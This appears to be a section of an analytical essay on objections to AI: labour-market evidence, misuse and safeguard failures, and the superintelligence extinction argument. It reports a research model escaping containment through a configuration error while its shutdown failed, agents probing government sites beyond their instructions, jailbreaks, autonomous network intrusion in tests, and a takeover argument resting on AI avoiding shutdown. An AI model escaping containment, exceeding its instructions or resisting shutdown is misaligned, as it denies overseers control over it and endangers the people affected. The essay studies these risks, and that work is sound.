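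Another problem is that exposed occupations were already declining relative to the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. They did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and their lead grew by about 13 points. It has since shrunk by about 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute 13 of those points to the end of the boom, which leaves 17 to explain. The lead was back to its pre-pandemic size by November 2022, so if the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then.

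Morgan Frank and colleagues found that prospects in jobs exposed to AI began to worsen before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have caused that early decline. Nemecek reports that the risk of unemployment in these jobs rose before the release and then levelled off in most states. In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates of 2021 and 2022 entered these jobs at lower rates than earlier classes.

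Interest rates could have caused it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and job advertisements in exposed occupations started falling that year. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that this timing fits interest rates better than AI. They also show how a general hiring slowdown can look like a problem specific to the young. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year but also dismiss nobody. Everyone gets a year older, so the group aged 22 to 25 goes from

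4 × 100 = 400 to 3 × 100 = 300,

a fall of 25%. Older age groups stay the same size, because the people who leave each group are replaced by those who were a year too young for it. Employers treated every age alike, but only the youngest group shrank. Hiring really has slowed. The Upjohn Institute's *New Hires Quality Index continues to climb* (2026) puts US hiring rates 8% below their level before the pandemic.

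Brynjolfsson and colleagues have reasonable answers to both points. They find a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that need no degree, where many people start work before 22. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the 18-point difference is almost unchanged when they account for this sensitivity. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms.

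Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. New staff learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which makes beginners less valuable to an employer. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records, but the link remained. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements.

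ADP's clients may also not be typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the true national figure could be zero. The two sources nearly agree for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They disagree most about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain part of the disagreement. The national effect is therefore probably smaller than 19%, although there is better evidence for a large effect in office industries.

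When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls to an earlier version of the study, the decline in entry-level jobs exposed to AI was not notable until 2024. SIEPR's reviewers reasonably suggest that other causes could explain the fall in hiring around 2022, when AI could do little office work, and that AI is a more plausible cause from 2024.

### Losing a job and finding one

Unemployment can rise without any increase in layoffs. If employment is steady, the unemployment rate settles at

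unemployment rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*),

where *s* is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. With *s* at 1% and *f* at 25%, unemployment is about 3.8%. If *f* drops to 20%, it rises to about 4.8%, even though nobody is more likely to lose a job.

*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, shows that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with greater AI exposure, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are not leaving their jobs faster than others, but they take longer to find new ones.

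Economists at the Richmond Fed found the same pattern in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026). They report that the job-finding rate fell most for people with stable work histories, and fell further in occupations highly exposed to AI. But less exposed workers account for about half of the total decline since mid-2023, according to *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026). AI can't be the whole explanation, since all kinds of workers are finding it harder to get hired.

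Older workers may have the most trouble finding work once they are unemployed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are affected most and that finding a job takes about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the ADP results, since a 45-year-old accountant may be unlikely to lose a job but have great trouble replacing it, while a 23-year-old may never get a first job.

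### New graduates

Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, according to SIEPR. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a further jump that summer, when employers were using AI more widely. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two points higher from June to August, so they compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They also compared the graduates with older graduates and with young people without a degree.

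Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise on either comparison. They then added graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently, whom official figures leave out. Including this "sidelined" group raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. They also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that allow remote work, which gives some support to Lambert and Schindler's explanation.

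*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, contains much worse news for some graduates. Among those with the greatest AI exposure, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Fairlie and Wu would probably have missed this. If a fifth of graduates were 5 points less likely to have a job and the rest were unaffected, the average would change by only

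0.2 × 5 = 1 point,

which is hard to detect in a household survey. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed.

### How the results fit together

Instead of comparing occupations by exposure, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, extended the 2005–19 trend in white-collar jobs to the present. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the trend leads to about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. About 700,000 of the missing jobs have disappeared since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million. The other 800,000 are jobs that the trend predicted but that were never created. Any lasting change since 2019 would produce a shortfall of this kind, and the researchers mention interest rates and the end of the pandemic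 hiring boom as possible causes.

The best-known evidence from outside the United States is reassuring. In a 2025 paper, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked Danish workers' use of AI to data on their employers. SIEPR reports that AI changed how people divided their time between tasks but had not yet affected employment, hours or earnings. The paper predates the more capable systems of 2026. British data look more like the American payroll records, with less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

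| Study | Who or what it covers | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations, at ADP's clients | The same age group in less exposed occupations | Employment 19% lower than if it had kept pace |
| Kaymak | Workers in more exposed occupations | Workers in less exposed ones | Unemployment rose more, because finding work takes longer |
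| SIEPR | The most exposed fifth of workers | The least exposed fifth | Unemployment rose by 0.77 points since 2022, against 0.85 |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates, summer 2026 | Earlier summers, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates with the greatest AI exposure | Not limited to the unemployed | Initial employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
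| Burning Glass Institute, in Irwin and Brown | All white-collar jobs | The 2005–19 trend | 1.5 million fewer jobs |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, in SIEPR | Danish workers and firms | Workers' use of AI | Tasks changed; employment, hours and pay did not |

Most of these results can be true together. If employers respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners and keeping their existing staff, employment among young workers falls in exposed occupations while total employment barely changes. Unemployment figures for each occupation also leave out many people affected, because statisticians classify the unemployed by their last job, and someone looking for a first job has none. The Dallas Fed found that young people's employment in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the workforce, as students do when they graduate.

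Kaymak finds that unemployment rose more in exposed occupations, but SIEPR finds that it rose slightly less. Their definitions of exposure may explain the difference. SIEPR used an index from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, while Kaymak measured exposure to AI's capabilities. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, including the 2021 index, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13% on all of them. The result for young workers therefore seems less sensitive to the choice of measure than the result for workers of all ages.

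The latest ADP figures may show the first sign of a broader effect. Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reports that employment in highly exposed occupations shrank by 0.2% in the year to June 2026 while employment in the least exposed grew by 0.6%, a small difference over a single year. Brookings finds that the mix of occupations in the American workforce has been changing about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, and that the change has not sped up since ChatGPT's release.

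### How far businesses use AI

AI can hardly replace workers at firms that do not use it, so adoption limits how large its effect could be so far. Estimates vary widely:

- About 20% of US firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that SIEPR cites. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported in December 2026 that the figure had reached a quarter.
- Over 40% of employed people use AI at work, according to a household survey that SIEPR also cites.
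- Over half of the customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, pay for AI. They include an unusual number of technology firms.
- Two-thirds of the Texas firms that the Dallas Fed surveyed in May 2026 used AI, up from 40% two years earlier, according to Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*.

Much of the variation comes from what each survey counts. Large firms adopt AI more often than small ones. If nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 210, and only the tenth uses AI, then 10% of firms use it but 70% of people work for a firm that does. The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025 from AI use in producing goods and services to any use of AI, so its figures from before and after the change are not comparable.

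Most firms use AI for only one or two functions, or only occasionally. Employees often use it infrequently too. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

Few firms report any effect on jobs. About 5% told the Census Bureau that AI had changed their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. In an Atlanta Fed survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Ramp's economists found that employment at firms that adopted AI grew by 10% over the next two years, but AI may not have caused this growth, because firms that are already growing have more money to spend on new software.

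### Layoffs that firms attribute to AI

Many companies have named AI as a reason for cutting staff, but their statements are weak evidence that AI did the work of the people they dismissed. Executives have a motive to give this reason. Investors keep asking them how they will save money with AI, and Brookings points out that blaming AI makes a chief executive look better than admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused technology companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs.

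Some of these layoffs are connected to AI even though AI did not replace the workers. A company that dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, even if no AI system can do their work. To tell these cases from replacement, researchers would need to know whether the tasks still get done, and by whom or what. Company announcements rarely include this information.

Announcements can also miss AI's effects, because companies don't announce the hires they decide not to make. Personnel managers told researchers that AI's effects appear more in merged roles and in vacancies that firms choose not to fill. Government records are better evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. If that result holds up, AI has reduced employment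 through layoffs as well as through less hiring.

### What the data can say about human-level AI

The figures are good evidence that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. They also moderately support the modest jobs objection, at least for young people looking for office work. The strong objection is about machines that could do nearly all intellectual work, which no employer has had. Today's low rates of job loss therefore do not show that workers' jobs would be safe from human-level AI, nor do the losses among young people show that other workers will lose their jobs too.

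More data of the same kind may not settle the matter in time. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise slightly before human-level AI arrives and then collapse, so both optimists and pessimists should expect a healthy labour market now. Employment records also lag behind the technology. Most of the figures here stop in the summer of 2026, and employers may still be working out what to do with the systems they bought the year before. Most of the data also come from years without a recession, but in the past firms have made most of their cuts to routine jobs during recessions.

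A more useful early sign would be whether people who can't get into exposed occupations find other work. So far many of them seem to, since employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in less exposed occupations has grown by about 10%. Young women likewise found other jobs when telephone companies stopped hiring operators. If AI systems came close to human level, they should start to take over the alternative office jobs too, and that growth would then come only from physical work and from jobs in which customers insist on a person.

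## Harm from people misusing AI and from AI failing

The objection that AI is dangerous covers three problems. People can misuse AI to cause harm deliberately. AI can fail when people use it as intended, for example by giving a patient bad advice. The safeguards that developers build against both can also fail. All three have already happened, which is enough to support the modest version of the objection, that such harm occurs and calls for safeguards. The strong version, that some of the harm will be catastrophic and no safeguard can prevent it, depends on how much harm AI adds and how well the safeguards work.

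### How much AI adds to misuse

A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock does little damage if the public library has a book on it. What matters is the difference AI makes:

added harm = harm with AI − harm without AI,

where in both cases

harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

AI can increase the number of attempts to cause harm by reducing the effort each one takes, or raise their chance of success by giving unskilled people expert help. Defenders can also use AI, which lowers that chance.

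Other obstacles also limit what AI can add. Suppose an attack needs a plan, materials and practical skill, and a would-be attacker has a 50% chance of managing the first, 10% the second and 2% the third. The chance of managing all of them is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.1%.

Even an AI system that always produced a perfect plan would raise the chance of success only to 0.2%. If planning had been the step with a 2% chance of success, the same system would have made overall success 50 times as likely. Researchers therefore try to find out which steps hold attackers back and whether AI helps with those.

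### Breaking into a test network

Cyberattacks have few physical obstacles, so an AI agent might do the whole job. The hardest published test of this is in the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and set AI agents to break into it without human help. In earlier test networks its staff had left a weak route for the models to find. This time they left none, and they followed many standard defensive practices. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

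| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The result is unlikely to be luck, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of twelve successes in a row. The institute had expected the network to stay difficult for much longer. In April, a model had completed the earlier network for the first time, but that one was much easier, being small and weakly defended.

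Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that most of the test's conditions made the task easier. The institute switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse such work. The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and remove them. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. But the models had no internet access or login details, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than the test showed. The result is good evidence that AI agents can find their own way through a hardened network, but weak evidence about whether they could do so unnoticed at a real company.

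The low cost matters because attackers can pay for many failed attempts. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded against real companies, each success would cost about $16,800 in computing, far less than many ransom demands.

Other tests show rapid progress, with limits. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, its highest level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way a model can reach that level is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The institute says its results support the rating.

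### Real attacks and better defences

Attackers already use AI agents against real organisations. On 22 October the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly disrupted its personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. According to press reports summarised in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026), the attackers used Artex, a publicly available AI hacking tool. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. It took several applications offline as a precaution. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that most were working again by 19 November.

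*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. But the agency added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would lack, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. So far, AI has mostly increased the number and speed of attempts.

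AI-assisted attacks can also increase without an equal increase in total attacks. If more burglars start using cars, police will record more burglaries involving cars even if the total number of burglaries stays the same. At the beginning of November, British officials had not yet seen attackers exploit more software flaws, although companies were finding and fixing far more of them, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

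Those repairs are a benefit to weigh against the harm. Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to search its own cloud system for mistakes and found one, which was previously unknown and would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

AI can also prove that software is free of certain flaws. Claude has proved security properties of 123 software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would even prefer AI-written code with such a proof to code written by hand. But a proof covers only the property it states. Proving that a library can't crash with a memory error doesn't help a company that leaves a password in a public file. The NCSC's examples of what AI agents find within minutes are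 mistakes like that, such as a forgotten key.

Cyber attackers probably have the advantage over defenders for now. An attacker can run an AI agent on somebody else's network and accept any damage it causes, while a company that lets an agent control its defences risks shutting down its own business. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues in Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. This advantage may not last, because once defenders fix a flaw, no attacker can exploit it, even with better AI.

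### Whether AI helps novices with biological weapons

The worst plausible misuse of AI is helping someone cause an epidemic. Lack of information is only one obstacle to doing this. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons and failed, although it had money and trained scientists. Researchers have therefore separately tested how much AI helps with planning and with laboratory work.

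AI has become more helpful for planning biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams plan an imaginary attack using the internet, with or without a language model. Experts who graded the plans found no significant difference. A year later Anthropic ran a similar trial with Claude Opus 4, and participants who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The company could not rule out that the model would give novices serious help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without on difficult biology problems, all done on a computer.

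Laboratory work has given a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt harmless laboratory tasks over eight weeks, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (about 5%), compared with five without it (about 7%). These numbers are too small to show much about whether AI helps or hinders people in completing the core tasks. On single tasks the AI group did slightly better, and the researchers' best estimate is that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

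Together, the trials suggest that AI has made information much easier to find and understand, but has helped less with hands-on work. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, however, and those of late 2026 may do better. A model that monitors the work through a camera and corrects mistakes as they happen might teach practical skills far better than one that answers typed questions.

Expert forecasts give some idea of what is at stake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. If AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, the estimate rose to 1.5%. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic genetic material, it fell back to 0.4%. Over ten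 years, the middle figure comes to

1 − 0.985<sup>10</sup> ≈ 14%,

compared with about 3% at the original rate and 4% with the safeguards. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the institute published the survey. These are judgements about an event with hardly any precedents, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. Still, they count against the strong danger objection in one respect, because the experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

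### Chatbots in ordinary use

More than a billion people use AI, so even rare failures can affect many of them. The most serious allegations involve deaths. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company now faces more than a dozen private suits. Eight state attorneys general sued it in October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to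 its protections for younger users.

These complaints are one side's accusations. Transcripts can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but it is much harder to establish whether that person would have lived without those messages.

Studies have measured how many users are in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to

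0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million and 0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people.

These figures show how often a chatbot's answer could help or harm someone, but they do not show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. About one in twenty American adults seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any product with this many users will have many who are in danger.

There is less evidence on whether chatbots cause psychological harm. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors record chatbot use only if it comes up. It could also be lower, because some patients may have turned to a chatbot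 because they were becoming delusional. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how much to use them, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

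Harm from medical advice is easier to trace. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting salt from his diet and replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which is poisonous over time. After three months he was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. But the doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell exactly what advice he had received.

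A chatbot can also fail to help people even when it can give the right answer. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what was wrong and where to seek care. Language models given the descriptions directly identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who used whatever method they normally would. Users left out important details or overlooked the right suggestion among several. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The experiment shows why a model's score on a medical exam is a poor guide to how much it helps patients.

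In the test of chatbots' voting answers before the US midterms, about one in three of Claude's answers was wrong, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's, according to NPR. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the organisation behind the test says it got similar results on the ordinary website. If a million voters each asked one question, 140,000 would get a wrong answer at the overall error rate of 14%. We don't know how many of them would then fail to vote, since some would check the answer elsewhere or ask about something that made no difference.

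As with misuse, judging the harm from ordinary use requires comparing what happens with AI to what would happen without it. Some people who ask a chatbot about chest pain would otherwise have called a doctor and others would have done nothing, but a count of bad answers doesn't distinguish between them.

### When safeguards fail

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes get around this with specially written prompts called jailbreaks. In tests with jailbreaks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent of one another, the chance that at least one would succeed is

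1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 59%.

In practice the attempts would not be independent, and a developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying. This is why OpenAI also monitors users and restricts its more permissive version to approved security specialists.

Neither measure works on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of their safeguards. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, and the AI Security Institute has since found a smaller gap. The Decoder puts the gap at about seven months on a simulated network attack. If that held for Zero Energy, by mid-2027 anyone could download a model able to solve it, though the institute warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat the latest advances. Safeguards on closed models may therefore delay misuse by only months, which helps only if defenders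 use that time to repair their systems.

Developers also have to contain models that are still in training. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm but the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

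OpenAI announced in October that training had resumed. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also wants to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable, before continuing such training. The aviation and nuclear industries already use safety cases, but *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also from OpenAI, concedes that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult.

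Using several safeguards helps most when they fail for unrelated reasons. If containment and automatic shutdown each failed one time in ten, independently, both would fail only one time in a hundred. A shared cause, such as hurried engineering, would make joint failure more likely. In September both did fail, and the last safeguard was a person, who eventually stopped the run by hand.

Besides the September case, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real computer systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that these incidents did not appear to have exposed any non-public information. Experiments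 are needed to settle whether such behaviour means that AI systems pursue goals of their own. The known safeguard failures have done limited damage, but they show that companies can lose track of what their systems are doing.

### What incident counts can show

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. Maslej and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, used one such collection, the AI Incident Database, and counted 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. This does not show that AI became more dangerous to use, because

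reported incidents = number of users × harms per user × share of harms reported.

ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled, from 100 million in November 2023 to 300 million in December 2024. If AI use as a whole grew as fast and people reported the same share of harms, then harms per user changed by a factor of

1.56 ÷ 3 = 0.52,

so they fell by almost half. If the share reported had meanwhile dropped by two-thirds, harms per user would have risen by 56%. Nobody knows the total use or the share reported well enough to say which is closer to the truth.

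Incident counts can still show that a type of harm exists and how it happens, and verified cases set a minimum for how often it has happened. But counts are a bad way to compare companies, because a company that doesn't disclose problems looks safer. OpenAI, for example, has started to publish reports of worrying behaviour by its models, which adds to its count. Most of these limitations don't apply to driverless taxis, because operators know how many miles their cars have driven and US regulators require them to report crashes. Researchers can therefore calculate a crash rate and compare it with human drivers'.

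*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), the broadest assessment of this evidence, also says that systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled fraud and blackmail are remain limited, although their occurrence is well documented. More than 100 experts wrote the report, with the backing of over 30 countries and international organisations. It finds that criminals and state-backed attackers were using AI, but does not settle whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. On biological weapons, it says it is hard to tell how much practical obstacles still hinder novices. The report came out in February, before the Zero Energy test and the rise in attacks that the NCSC has seen, both of which make the cyber risk look more serious than it did then. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be the most direct way to reduce the remaining uncertainty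 about biological weapons.

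## The argument that superintelligent AI could kill everyone

The extinction objection is about AI systems that nobody could stop, unlike the OpenAI model whose safeguards failed in September, which a person could still stop by hand. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom developed both ideas in *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend the strong version of the objection in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

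The argument has five premises:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Its goals may not be the ones its developers intended.
3. Most goals would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off.
4. It could overpower humanity.
5. People would not correct or stop it in time.

If all five premises are true, a superintelligence could permanently take control from people, and they might not survive what it did next. The "may" in the second premise is enough to support the modest objection that the chance of extinction is too large to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the stronger claim that the goals will almost certainly be wrong.

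*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes the writer Michael Shermer's complaint that AI extinction scenarios depend on a long series of conditions, and that the disaster would be prevented if any one of them failed. That is true, but the conditions are not independent, since a system able to overpower humanity would also be hard to stop. Each new superintelligence would also create another chance for all the conditions to be met.

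### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Even if machines can match people, they might not be able to far exceed them. Good's reason for thinking they could was self-improvement. A machine that is good at AI research builds a better machine, which is better still at AI research, and so on. Bostrom described the speed of this process with a formula:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the system ÷ difficulty of improving it.

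Once AI does the research, each improvement increases the effort. But the difficulty may also increase as researchers use up the easy ideas. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year. If each round takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 years,

however many rounds there are. If each round takes 50% longer than the one before, ten rounds take

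1 + 1.5 + 1.5<sup>2</sup> + … + 1.5<sup>9</sup> ≈ 113 years.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of an intelligence explosion rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Bostrom assumed that improving machine intelligence would rapidly become easier, partly because computing had improved so fast. According to a *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. For example, doubling a chess program's computing power doesn't make it twice as good at chess. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, takes the danger seriously but points out that learning from experiments sometimes means waiting for a slow natural process, and that even a one-second test is slow for a computer.

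Recent evidence makes rapid self-improvement more plausible than it was when Thorstad wrote. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest software tasks that AI can complete half the time, judged by how long they take skilled people. Between 2019 and 2024 that length doubled about every seven months, and since then it has doubled every three to four. Over two years, a doubling time of 7 months multiplies it by

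2<sup>24/7</sup> ≈ 11,

while a doubling time of 3.5 months multiplies it by

2<sup>24/3.5</sup> ≈ 116.

METR also found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. This is evidence that Good's loop has already begun. It doesn't show that the loop will keep accelerating, because spending on chips and researchers has also grown and people still direct the work.

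Some critics think the idea of superintelligence makes no sense. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call it "incoherent as usually conceptualized", arguing that intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. The writer Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), using an old parody, that the same reasoning would prove that no machine can be larger than a human. Whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person depends on what you measure, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure.

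Alexander's reply works because the extinction argument doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. A system that wrote worse poetry than people could still be dangerous if it far exceeded them at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, says their best arguments show at most that superintelligence will arrive later and be more uneven than its prophets expect. The first premise would still hold if superintelligence took 50 years to build, though people would have longer to prepare for it.

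### Whether an intelligent system would have good goals

The second premise relies on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a chess program that scores positions and searches for the best move will choose moves that help it win. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will use the same search skill to lose as quickly as it can.

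Understanding what people value is different from caring about it. A successful con artist, for example, often understands a victim's hopes very well. Some people object that a sufficiently intelligent system would work out what is morally right and do it, but this would follow only if moral knowledge always motivated whoever had it. Philosophers have disputed that for centuries, so it would be rash to rely on it.

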